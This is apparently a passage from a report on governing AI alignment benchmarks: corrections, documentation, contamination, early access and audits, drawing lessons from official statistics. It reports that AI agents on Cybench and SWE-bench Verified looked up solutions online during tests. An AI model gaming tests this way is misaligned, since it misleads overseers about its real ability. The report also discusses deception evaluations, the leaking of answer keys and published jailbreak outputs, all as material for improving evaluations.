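Leaving a dataset alone is easiest to justify when people use it only to rank systems. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of its problems, and the order of the models hardly changed, presumably because most of the errors lowered every model's score by a similar amount. A year's delay in the correction would have mattered little to someone who wanted to know which model was best at mathematics. Frequent small changes would have done more harm to the ranking, because two models tested a month apart would have been scored on slightly different tests.

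That reasoning fails for a regulator who needs to know how often a model deceives people, because an error that affects every model equally still makes every rate wrong. It also fails when errors affect some models more than others. A grader that misjudges one company's style of refusal, or a shortcut that only some models have learned, changes the ranking as well as the percentages. Alignment datasets probably have more of these uneven errors than mathematics tests do, because their scores depend more on how a judge reads free text.

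The researcher can decide when to publish each correction by estimating its effect on the score. Suppose five of the 500 prompts have faulty rubrics. Dropping them can't move a 12% failure rate by more than about one point, so the fix can wait for the January version, with a notice online in the meantime. If the scoring program has reversed the labels on 100 prompts, the rate could be off by up to 20 points, and waiting would mislead everyone who uses the score. The researcher should then withdraw the old figure at once, say why, and restate it for every system whose answers were saved.

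Postponing corrections for too long also risks other people making their own. At least five versions of Humanity's Last Exam have been in circulation: the preview, the 2,500 questions, FutureHouse's subset, HLE-Verified and HLE-Diamond. Each later version improved on something, but together they make the name less informative. An agency avoids this because it owns the series and has a duty to maintain it, whereas the author of a public dataset has no such duty and may have moved to another job. Naming a maintainer, or agreeing on who takes over, would help more here than another formula.

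The policy should also cover retirement. Artificial Analysis lists 14 legacy tests beside the nine in its current index, although some of the 14 are older versions of tests it still uses. An author can say in advance what would end the main series, for example that most new models fail fewer than 1% of the prompts for a year, or that an audit finds faults in more than a tenth of them. The final release should name a successor, if there is one, and include results for several systems on both datasets. The author should run these comparisons before announcing the retirement, because they are easiest to produce while the old models are still available.

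## What should be published about a dataset, and what should stay secret?

Whoever takes over a dataset needs to know how its author wrote the items and which ones are faulty. People who rely on its scores need much the same information. But developers can train a model on anything the author publishes, and a model trained on the test items may pass the test without being any more honest. Authors therefore have to decide how much to publish and who may see the rest.

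### What a European quality report contains

Some of the 19 headings in the European offices' shared template describe the figures, including their definitions, units and reference period. Others cover the office's legal mandate, its rules on confidentiality and release, how it processes data, its costs, and the burden on respondents. Most of the rest cover the quality dimensions, and revisions have a separate heading.

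The next table lists proposed fields for an alignment dataset, adapted from the most useful headings. The entries for the 500 prompts are invented.

| Field | European heading | Entry for the 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Relevance | Comparing versions of a customer-service model. Unsuitable for estimating how often real customers are deceived |
| Definition of the behaviour | Statistical presentation | An answer is deceptive if it would lead the user to believe something the prompt shows to be false |
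| Source of items | Statistical processing | One researcher wrote 50 templates in March 2025, and a program made ten variants of each |
| Labelling policy | Statistical processing | The full rubric, with graded examples of half-truths and misreadings |
| Raters | Statistical processing | Two former sales staff, with each one's grades on 250 answers |
| Grader version | Statistical processing | The judge model's exact version, instructions, settings and dates of use |
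| Known errors | Accuracy | The judge caught 45 of 50 deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 6 of 200 honest ones. Five prompts have faulty rubrics |
| Revision history | Data revision | Version 1.1 dropped the five faulty prompts, which lowered failure rates by 0.4 points on average |
| Early access | Release policy | Which companies saw the prompts before publication, when and why |

A dataset's labelling policy should be published in full, not shortened to a sentence. Without the full rubric, a reader can't tell whether a deception score includes half-truths and misreadings. *Improving Digital Safety Evaluation Datasets*, a project in its first year with no results yet, starts from the complaint that many widely used safety datasets don't disclose the policy behind their labels or the origin of their content. The project plans to audit such datasets and build a new one, which it will publish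 with its policy.

A blank template also doesn't show authors how much detail to give. Eurostat's handbook addresses this by reprinting real reports and pointing out their gaps. For example, it notes that one British census report gives a release date but doesn't say how users can find the release calendar. Eurostat also has an indicator that measures the share of documentation fields an office has filled in. The indicator is useful mainly as a reminder, because an author who completed eight of the nine fields above would score 89% even if the missing field was the list of known errors.

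### Datasheets, benchmark cards and NIST's drafts

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, first circulated in 2018 and proposed that every machine learning dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet explains why the dataset was made, who funded it, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, what it is suitable for, and how it is distributed and maintained. A good datasheet would supply most of the information in the table above. But the format is meant for any machine learning data, including training data, and has no standard place for a judge model's version or error rates. *BenchmarkCards* (2024), by Anna Sokol and colleagues, is better suited to evaluation datasets. It provides a standard form for describing a language-model benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations.

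NIST issued two relevant drafts in 2026. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is for people who run automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to share details and data, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

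The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as necessary for judging the safety of AI agents. On a customer-service test, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they studied. The final scores would not have shown this.

NIST's second draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July and covers both models and datasets. NIST describes it as guidance with lists of fields that documentation should or could include, and plans to offer a later version to a standards organisation as the basis for a voluntary standard.

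These efforts only partly cover alignment datasets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample, which would supply the "known errors" field. But it excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and include most alignment datasets. It also excludes advice on building new tests.

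Datasheets and benchmark cards lack several of the agencies' fields, such as the release calendar, rules on early access, user survey results, and measured delays. A datasheet records whether someone will correct errors, but not how much past corrections changed the results. The missing fields record how an organisation behaves over the years. They seem excessive for a dataset that someone publishes once and leaves alone, but companies and regulators increasingly follow alignment scores over time, as they do official statistics.

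### Can anyone run the test?

Users also need working code and instructions. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked the code and instructions of 31 safety benchmarks from November 2022 to November 2024. The benchmarks cover jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and hallucination (invented facts). Two researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code and gave up if it still didn't work after four hours. Where their results differed, the paper counts the better one.

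The code ran unmodified for 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%). Another nine needed changes, three never ran, and seven had no public code. Five benchmarks (16%) had flawless installation guides. Only two (6%) mentioned ethical considerations alongside the code, though most of the accompanying papers discussed them.

Chu and colleagues conclude that 61% of the repositories need modifications before they run, but this figure includes the seven benchmarks without code. Half of the 24 with code ran unmodified, which is still a poor result. The paper found no significant improvement over the two years, although some of its half-year groups contain only two or three benchmarks.

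Broken code can also make results harder to compare. OpenAI changed the commands in its software library in 2023, which caused problems in six of the 27 public repositories. One of the two testers rewrote the commands, while the other added code to make the old ones work. Two laboratories that report results "on the same benchmark" may also have made undocumented changes like these. A list of exact software versions would prevent most of these problems.

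The lack of ethical guidance matters because some of these repositories contain dangerous text. JailbreakBench's companion repository had 1,803 answers to attempted jailbreaks, 940 of them marked as successful. The answers included phishing instructions and were all in plain text, without a warning. A warning would probably do little to deter a criminal. Leaving the successful answers out of the public version would do more, and researchers who need them could request them.

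Chu and colleagues also looked at what predicts adoption, using citations per day as a proxy. The strongest predictor was the h-index of the best-known author, which combines how much someone has published with how often others cite it. Its correlation with citations per day was 0.71. Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations than those without accessible code, but measures of how well the code was written did not correlate significantly with citations.

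These results are tentative. People cite benchmarks they never run, and prominent researchers may write better benchmarks. With only 27 repositories, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation with code quality. It also found no clear difference between code that ran and code that didn't. But if the broad pattern is right, authors get little reward for careful documentation, and better templates alone won't change that.

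### How test items leak

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Much of it is probably accidental, because developers train models on text from the web, where copies of public datasets appear in code repositories, papers and blog posts. Items can also leak when someone tests a model hosted on the developer's servers, because the developer may keep the prompts for training. Some developers may also write training examples that closely resemble a popular test.

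An agent with internet access can find answers during the test itself. NIST found examples in the logs of its own capability tests. On the hacking test Cybench, agents searched the web for walkthroughs, and at least 0.3% of the logs contained a solution obtained this way. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up later versions of the software they were supposed to fix, and at least 0.1% of the logs contained a solution found like that. These shares are small, but they don't include anything the models had memorised in training.

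A contaminated model remembers the answers to a mathematics test. The 500 deception prompts have no single right answer to remember, but contamination could still improve a model's score much more than its honesty. For example, the model could learn from the prompts to disclose everything in conversations about used cars, but it might go on hiding failed software tests from its employer.

### How to detect contamination

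The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items, though an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Usually only the developer can do this search, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

One method, from Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023), detects contamination using the order of the items. Authors often publish a dataset in an arbitrary order, and a model trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than any other. The tester shuffles the items 99 times and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to all 100 orders. Without contamination, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. For the 500 prompts, the tester should shuffle the templates but keep each template's variants together, since ten similar prompts in a row are easier to predict even without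 contamination. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

Another method is to write new items of the same kind, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues did in 2024 for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of overfitting.

Comparing old and new prompts in a deception test takes many new templates. Suppose a model deceives the user on 4% of the old prompts and 9% of the new ones. With 25 new templates of ten variants each, and the design effect of 3.7, the margin of error on the 5-point gap is 7.6 points. Getting it below 5 points would take about 100 new templates. The gap could also arise because the new prompts are harder. To check, the researcher can run both sets on a model trained before the old prompts were published. If that model also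 does 5 points worse on the new set, contamination is unlikely to be the cause.

### What secrecy costs

The easiest protection to add is a canary string, a long random code that the author puts in every file of the dataset. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, outsiders know that it trained on at least one such document. The items stay public, so outsiders can still scrutinize them, but a canary works only if developers look for it and people who copy the items also copy the code. BIG-bench, a large collection of capability tests, included a canary, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its results.

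Keeping the items private gives stronger protection, but outsiders can't find and report mistakes in items they haven't seen. FutureHouse found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test, within months of the final version. The errors in FrontierMath, which is mostly private, came out only after Epoch AI's own review, about 18 months after the launch. These two cases don't prove that secrecy delays corrections.

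A private test set also stays private only if the tester controls the computer used for testing. NIST's new Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation does this by testing volunteers' models on hidden data in an isolated environment. Its first three tasks concern image analysis. To use this arrangement for alignment, developers would have to hand over their models, which they guard at least as closely as authors guard their test items.

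Scores can also reveal a secret answer key, much as totals can reveal a number hidden in a table. In its farm survey, the United Kingdom hides any table cell that describes fewer than five farms. If the table has subtotals, it also hides a second cell, because otherwise anyone could find the missing number by subtraction. Similarly, a developer that can submit answers to 500 multiple-choice questions as often as it likes can work out the key by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score moves by 0.2 percentage points. Limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores makes this much harder.

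Replacing the items regularly limits the damage from any leak, but it makes scores harder to compare over time and leaves less time to find faults before the items are used for scoring. Authors can make up for some of the lost scrutiny by publishing each set when they retire it, as exam boards do with old papers. Outsiders then find the errors late, but the authors can still correct the old scores and avoid the same mistakes in the next set.

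Keeping test items secret is only partly like keeping survey answers confidential. A statistical agency hides individual answers to protect the people who gave them, and a leak would not make the published unemployment rate wrong. A leaked test, however, makes future scores on it invalid.

### Who may see official figures early?

Statistical offices also have rules about who can see a figure before its release, since a trader could profit from seeing inflation figures early and a minister could use the time to prepare a response. According to the CSO, Ireland's statistical office, the European rule is that everyone gets equal access at the same time, and any exception must be limited, well justified, controlled and made public. Anyone requesting an exception from the CSO must work for a public body and apply at least ten working days ahead.

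Eurostat's protocol on impartial access (Eurostat, 2014) governs who may see its figures before release. Eurostat issues news releases at 11:00. European Commission departments that rely on the figures, and the European Central Bank, may see selected releases after 16:00 on the previous working day. They must first sign an agreement, and may use this early access only to prepare for questions. Eurostat publishes which kinds of data they see and when. Partners who check the figures before release must accept the same obligations as Eurostat's staff, and the staff record who received what.

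Countries differ on early access to official statistics. According to STATEC's *Pre-release access to statistical data*, Luxembourg's employment minister receives the unemployment results at 19:00 the day before publication. The Nordic countries allow no early access.

Rules on early access should be stricter for AI tests than for official statistics, because a developer that sees test items early can still change its model. A minister who sees the unemployment rate early can't change it, since the month is already over. In two well-known cases, however, the rules for AI tests were looser. Both cases involved tests of ability or users' preferences, not alignment.

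### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. In January 2025, after complaints online, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

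Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted the organisation should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later said it was withholding the solutions to about 50 problems as an independent check.

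There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. In April 2025, Epoch AI scored the public version of o3 at about 10%, but that version, its settings and the set of problems all differed from those behind OpenAI's figure. The 50 problems are also a weak check. If a model scores about 25%, its scores on the 50 problems and on the other 250 would have to differ by roughly 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

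Eurostat's rules would have prevented most of the dispute. A company can have good reasons to pay for a test and use it internally, but under those rules the company would have signed a written agreement stating the purpose, and the public would have known about its access before seeing the 25% result. Contributors could then have decided whether they still wanted to take part.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

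Chatbot Arena is a website on which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.)

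Picking the best of many results improves a score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points. The same effect would appear on the deception test. If a developer tests 27 versions that each have a 12% chance of deceiving the user on each prompt, the best will score about 9% through luck alone.

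LMArena, the organisation behind the site, rejected much of the criticism. It replied that its policy on pre-release testing was already public, that every developer could use such testing, and that a company doesn't treat its competitors unfairly by submitting more versions. It also disputed the paper's simulation of the advantage and some of the paper's figures. Its main defence was that it publishes scores only for models the public can use, so a developer cannot simply report its best private result.

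That defence is reasonable if the released model gets fresh votes, because luck in the earlier votes then no longer affects its ranking. But in April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the released model, which later ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

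Private testing lets developers find problems before the public does. A ban would also be hard to enforce on a public dataset, because any company can run it in secret. For a hosted or private test, the organiser can publish how many versions each developer tried and, after the release, all their scores. It should also score the final model on items that no earlier version has seen. New items matter more for the 500 prompts than for Chatbot Arena, where users keep writing new questions. A second run on the same 500 prompts would remove luck but still reward a model that had adapted to them.

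### Three levels of access

Authors can give different people different levels of access to a dataset. Eurostat's *Communicating and disseminating statistics* describes a system in which everyone can use the published figures and researchers can apply for anonymised individual records under certain conditions. A similar system for the 500 prompts could have three levels.

| Who has access | What they get | What they can check |
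|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All the fields in the documentation table, and results for each item by code number | The definition, the uncertainty and the history of corrections |
| Everyone | Ten of the 50 templates, with all their variants, the rubric and sample grades | Whether typical prompts test deception and the judge applies the rubric sensibly |
| Independent auditors | All the templates, the models' answers and the individual grades | Errors, duplicates and gaps in the whole dataset |

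The author should publish whole templates, because one variant of a template reveals most of the other nine. Someone else should choose the ten templates at random, since the author might pick the best ones. Random selection also means that if outsiders find no faults in the ten, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 11 of the 50 templates are faulty. That is still a wide margin, so auditors need to see the other 40.

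The public sample can also help detect contamination. Because the public templates were chosen at random, they should be about as hard as the private ones on average. If newer models improve much more on the ten public templates than on the 40 private ones, developers have probably trained on the public ones, deliberately or not. With only ten public templates, this comparison can detect only large effects.

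Auditors should sign an agreement that states their purpose and bars them from passing on the items or using them in training. The author should publish a list of who had access and when. Auditors also need the right to publish critical findings without the author's permission, as long as they don't reveal the private prompts. A developer that pays for the dataset may reasonably want to see it, but should not count as an independent auditor. If the developer gets access, a notice saying so should appear next to every score for its models.

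## Who checks that standards are met, and do the standards work?

An author can promise to show auditors every template and publish every correction, then stop once the dataset is popular. Such promises only help if somebody notices a breach and can act on it. Statistical systems combine several safeguards, which the last column of the table applies by analogy to the 500 prompts.

| Safeguard | In official statistics | For the 500 prompts |
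|---|---|---|
| Professional independence | The head of the office chooses methods and release dates without a minister's approval | The researcher can publish a bad score without asking the company that made the model |
| Self-assessment | Staff compare their own work with the Code's indicators | The researcher fills in a checklist |
| Peer review | Statisticians from other countries examine the office and recommend changes | Another laboratory reads the prompts and regrades some of the answers |
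| Outside audit or regulation | A body that doesn't produce the figures examines them and publishes its findings | An institute with access to all the templates does the same |

Europe's national statistical offices have reviewed each other in three rounds since 2005. By the third round, each team included statisticians from other national offices, an outside expert and someone from Eurostat. Most advanced statistical systems outside Europe only assess themselves, according to *European statistics: Potential to further improve quality* (2022), the European Court of Auditors' report on how well the European arrangements work.

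### What the EU's auditors found

The auditors concluded that European statistics are generally good enough for policymakers, businesses and citizens. They did not check the data that countries sent in, so they were mostly judging procedures, several of which they found weak.

After the second round of peer reviews, the national offices had 910 improvements to make. At the end of 2019, 155 of these (17%) were unfinished. Of the 910, 72 concerned professional independence, and 25 of those (35%) were unfinished, compared with about 16% of the rest. The auditors found that progress stalled when an improvement depended on a parliament or a ministry. An office can't itself change the law on who may dismiss its head, for example. Eurostat also mostly accepted the offices' own accounts of what they had done, and only questioned those accounts in the last year of monitoring.

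The offices under review had some control over what the reviewers saw, because each country's main office chose which other government bodies to include. One office left out the body responsible for figures on causes of death, which had failed to send Eurostat the required data two years in a row. An AI developer that chose which of its tests an auditor could see might similarly leave out those with known problems. The reviews are also infrequent. The second and third rounds were an average of seven and a half years apart, long enough for a company that replaces its model twice a year to release 15 models.

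Written standards did not always produce comparable figures. Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60–70% of dementia cases worldwide, but its share of recorded dementia deaths in 2018 was 3.4% in Malta and 99.9% in Romania. Guidelines for coding these deaths existed, but countries applied them differently, just as two judge models can apply one rubric differently. Eurostat may send staff to a country to check its deficit and national income figures, but it had no such power over the labour, business and health statistics that the audit covered. Eurostat also had no general revision policy, although its guidelines cover what such a policy should contain.

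The evidence for the rule against early access is better. The European Court of Auditors cites research on currency trading around the release of economic figures. The pound moved sharply in the hour before publication in the UK, where many people saw the figures early, but the krona did not in Sweden, where nobody outside the statistical office saw them early. The two countries differ in other ways, but this is a rare case where outsiders can see the effect of a quality rule in data the statistical office doesn't control.

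### The UK Labour Force Survey

The UK has a full-time regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which accredits official statistics that meet its code of practice. Yet the response rate of the Labour Force Survey, the country's main source of employment figures, fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*.

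A low response rate can bias an estimate in the same way as a gap in coverage. Suppose unemployment is 4% among people who answer the survey and 5% among those who don't. Before any adjustment, the estimate is 0.6 percentage points too low at a response rate of 39% and 0.9 points too low at 13%. Giving more weight to respondents from groups that rarely respond reduces this bias only if they resemble the people in those groups who didn't respond.

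The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, had many quality procedures, including a quality improvement plan for every production area. In *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, Devereux (2025) traces the failure to a budget decision. To avoid underspending, ONS let some departments spend above their allocations. Their spending forced ONS to make cuts everywhere, including in the household surveys, which had not been part of the plan to overspend. With too few interviewers, ONS removed an extra sample it had added during the pandemic, and almost immediately had to suspend the employment series in October 2023. Senior staff had warned about quality, but Devereux found that some at the top preferred to accuse them of lacking accountability.

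The regulator removed the survey's accreditation in November 2023, after the series had already been suspended. Removing it warned users but could not fund interviewers. Some critics also doubt the regulator's independence, because it is part of the UK Statistics Authority, which is also responsible for ONS. Research Live's *House of Commons committee recommends statistics body restructure* reports that a committee of MPs wanted to split the authority in two for this reason. Devereux puts more of the blame on how ONS set its priorities, and a separate regulator would not have changed ONS's budget.

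To help the survey recover, ONS brought back face-to-face interviews and the extra sample, hired interviewers and offered people more for taking part. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the UK Statistical System 2026* (2026), the response rate rose from 12.7% in the third quarter of 2023 to 21.3% in early 2025. The recovery is still fragile. In May and June 2026, ONS mistakenly assigned too few telephone interviewers to the survey and lost about 1,200 household interviews, or 19% of those in the affected part of the sample.

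In August 2026, McKeown and Woolford told the regulator in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* (2026) that ONS would not seek to have the old survey accredited again, because it wanted to concentrate on a replacement. Humpherson replied for the regulator in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, changing the status of 20 sets of statistics from "suspended" to "cancelled". They come from eight public bodies and include figures on smoking, the Welsh language and healthy life expectancy in Scotland, all of which rely on this survey or a related one. Humpherson adds that the decision does not reflect concerns about quality. The survey was improving when its label was downgraded, so a user who looked only at the label would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A quality badge for AI datasets could mislead in the same way if it didn't distinguish datasets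 that failed an assessment from those whose authors never asked for one.

The regulator can also act when it is unclear what a question measures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation* lists the 2021 census figures on gender identity in England and Wales, which lost their accreditation because it was uncertain what people's answers meant, despite the very large number of respondents.

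### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its employment figures for July and cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. William Beach, whom Trump had chosen for the post in his first term, criticised the dismissal.

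The revisions followed the bureau's normal procedure, in which two later estimates add late replies from employers and update the seasonal adjustment. The bureau cut its May figure by 125,000 jobs and its June figure by 133,000. These cuts were large, but close to its usual 90% margin of error for a monthly change. A real accuracy problem also appeared in September, when a preliminary comparison with the full count from unemployment insurance records suggested that the bureau had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%, about three times the average gap of the previous ten years.

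Dismissing the commissioner did not explain why the early estimates were so far off, which was a reasonable question. It also gave her successors a reason to avoid large revisions, which an office can do by correcting fewer mistakes. The bureau's staff did publish the even larger September revision a few weeks later, so they still followed the procedure at least the first time it was tested. But a revision policy depends on protecting the people who carry it out. An employee who runs deception tests at an AI company usually has less protection than McEntarfer had, because the employee has no fixed-term appointment and works for a company that wants to release the model.

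In the British case, ONS was free to publish what it liked but had not given its survey enough interviewers. In the American case, the bureau's procedure was sound, but the president disliked the result. A written standard could not have made up for the lack of interviewers or taken the place of independence.

### BetterBench

No regulator accredits AI benchmarks. The closest equivalent to an inspection is a scorecard from university researchers, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024). *BetterBench* scores 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It was the first broad assessment of its kind. Most of the benchmarks it covers test capabilities, but they also include TruthfulQA and version 0.5 of MLCommons' safety benchmark.

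At least two reviewers scored each benchmark from its paper, website and code. They gave 15 points for meeting a criterion in full, 10 for meeting it in part, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. They consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

| Stage | Number of criteria | Example of a criterion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | The developers define what they are testing | 10.7 |
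| Implementation | 11 | A script reproduces the published results | 6.1 |
| Documentation | 18 | The developers discuss the benchmark's limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Someone has checked the code within the last year | 9.7 |

Implementation was clearly the weakest stage. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy way to reproduce their published results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. A benchmark's popularity did not indicate its quality. MMLU, then one of the most widely used tests of general knowledge, had the lowest score at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scored 11.0. Developers announcing new models reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

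Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the scorecard weights all criteria equally, so listing a contact person earns as many points as writing a script that reproduces every result. A developer could therefore raise a benchmark's score by doing the easy things first. The researchers argue that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. That argument is fair if developers use the scorecard to improve their work, but weaker if buyers treat the score as a certificate. The criteria also leave out construct validity, because judging it would take experts in each subject. A deception dataset with a reversed answer key could still score well if it had a clear purpose, tidy code and a named contact.

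Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Measuring what Matters* examined the validity of 445 benchmarks, the 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks applied its own 37-point checklist, and Chu and colleagues tried to run the code instead of just checking that it existed. BetterBench's website accepts new benchmarks and corrections to its scores. But these projects describe the state of benchmarks at one time. They don't test whether developers who follow a checklist produce fewer faulty items or more accurate scores, so the case for checklists rests mostly on common sense. A researcher could test this by auditing random samples of items from benchmarks with high and low checklist scores and comparing the error rates.

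### Five developers of safety benchmarks

Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about how they see these problems. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry at the time and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

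The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said "we weren't really sure if it was being used". This developer had planned to keep improving the benchmark but, without feedback, lost the incentive. Only one of the five developers updated a benchmark regularly and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none.

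Statistical offices survey their users partly to avoid this situation. Even a short form asking people how they plan to use the files they download would help a dataset's author. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST, which already works with universities and companies, could collect feedback and pass it on.

The developers in industry also said that they did not rely on published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They used constantly changing internal tests based on user logs, complaints and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). One called published safety benchmarks part of a "PR campaign". If these developers are typical, outsiders cannot inspect most of the tests that inform release decisions, and standards for public datasets would not cover them.

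Five interviews can't show that leaving benchmarks without updates is typical. Even if the five were a random sample of all safety-benchmark developers, four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to more than 99%. The sample wasn't random, because Li and colleagues found the developers through professional contacts and social media. People may also describe their own practice too favourably. The interviews are better evidence of how neglect happens. An author who hears nothing from users has little reason to spend time on maintenance, and that explanation is plausible however many developers it applies to.

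Li and colleagues cite a related 2025 study, led by one of BetterBench's lead researchers, based on interviews with people who use benchmarks or have decided not to. Interviewees generally knew about the weaknesses of benchmarks and often considered benchmarks insufficient for making decisions. The two studies' findings are consistent, though both rely on people's accounts of their own work.

### Who writes the rules?

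Several bodies now publish rules or advice that could apply to alignment datasets. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks, including biased datasets, poor documentation, contamination, gaming and incentives that reward the wrong things. The review may influence EU policy, but it is research and isn't legally binding.

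ETSI, a European standards organisation that began in telecommunications, has gone further and written formulas for measuring data quality. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics, including completeness, accuracy, timeliness, traceability and label quality. It is a technical report and imposes no requirements, though it recommends turning the definitions into a formal specification. The metrics are for data in general, but the one for label quality explicitly covers labels used in evaluation as well as in training. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* describes the two trials of the metrics, which used sensor readings from aircraft engines and US census records, neither of which resembles a set of prompts for evaluating alignment.

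ETSI's formula for label quality divides the number of correct labels by the number of labels checked. This would be a poor way to assess a judge model. In the earlier example, where the model deceives its users in 2% of its answers, the judge that catches 90% of the lies labels 96.9% of all answers correctly. A judge that marks every answer "honest" would score higher, at 98%, despite never detecting a lie. The formula also requires a "gold standard" of expert-approved labels, which may not exist where raters disagree about values.

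The International Organization for Standardization has a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The second part provides quality measures and guidance on reporting them, according to *Artificial intelligence – Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, a page from the German standards body DIN. A European draft begun in September 2024 is closer to the subject of this report, since it covers test data as well as training data, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence – Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

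Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Both duties fall on the company that supplies the AI system, not on a researcher who publishes a set of prompts, even if the company uses them.

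| Source of rules | Does it cover evaluation data? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's 18 metrics | Partly. They are for data in general | No |
| ISO's data quality measures | Partly. They are for analytics and machine learning data | No |
| The European draft on AI datasets | Yes, along with training data | No |
| NIST's 2026 drafts | Yes. One is about running tests and the other about documentation | No |
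| Guidance from the network of government AI institutes | Yes, but it excludes most alignment tests | No |
| MLCommons' rules for AILuminate | Yes, for that benchmark only | Only for companies that want an official grade |
| The EU's AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, and it requires evaluations of the most powerful models | Yes, for the system's supplier |

The only binding rules in the table give little detail on how good an alignment dataset has to be. The most detailed advice is voluntary, and much of it was written for other kinds of data.

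### The case against formal standards

The framework was designed for permanent organisations with large budgets. Official statistics in Europe cost around €3 billion in 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors. Many alignment datasets are made by a few researchers who will soon move on to something else. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of grading to get mental health experts to agree on what was harmful. Even getting the experts into the same meeting was extremely hard. If every dataset had to meet that standard, there would be far fewer datasets.

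Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria, such as involving subject experts, are harder for researchers without money or connections to meet. A large AI company can hire experts and assign someone to fill in the forms. If journals and regulators accepted only datasets that met a demanding standard, companies would write more of the tests for their own products.

Much of what matters takes little work, however. Providing a version number, a contact address and a list of known faults takes an afternoon. Having two people grade 250 of the model's answers, at three minutes each, takes 25 hours. That is a lot of time for a student, but probably less than it takes to write 50 good templates. Requirements that need outside experts or years of maintenance are much harder to meet, and there is no reason to demand them of everyone.

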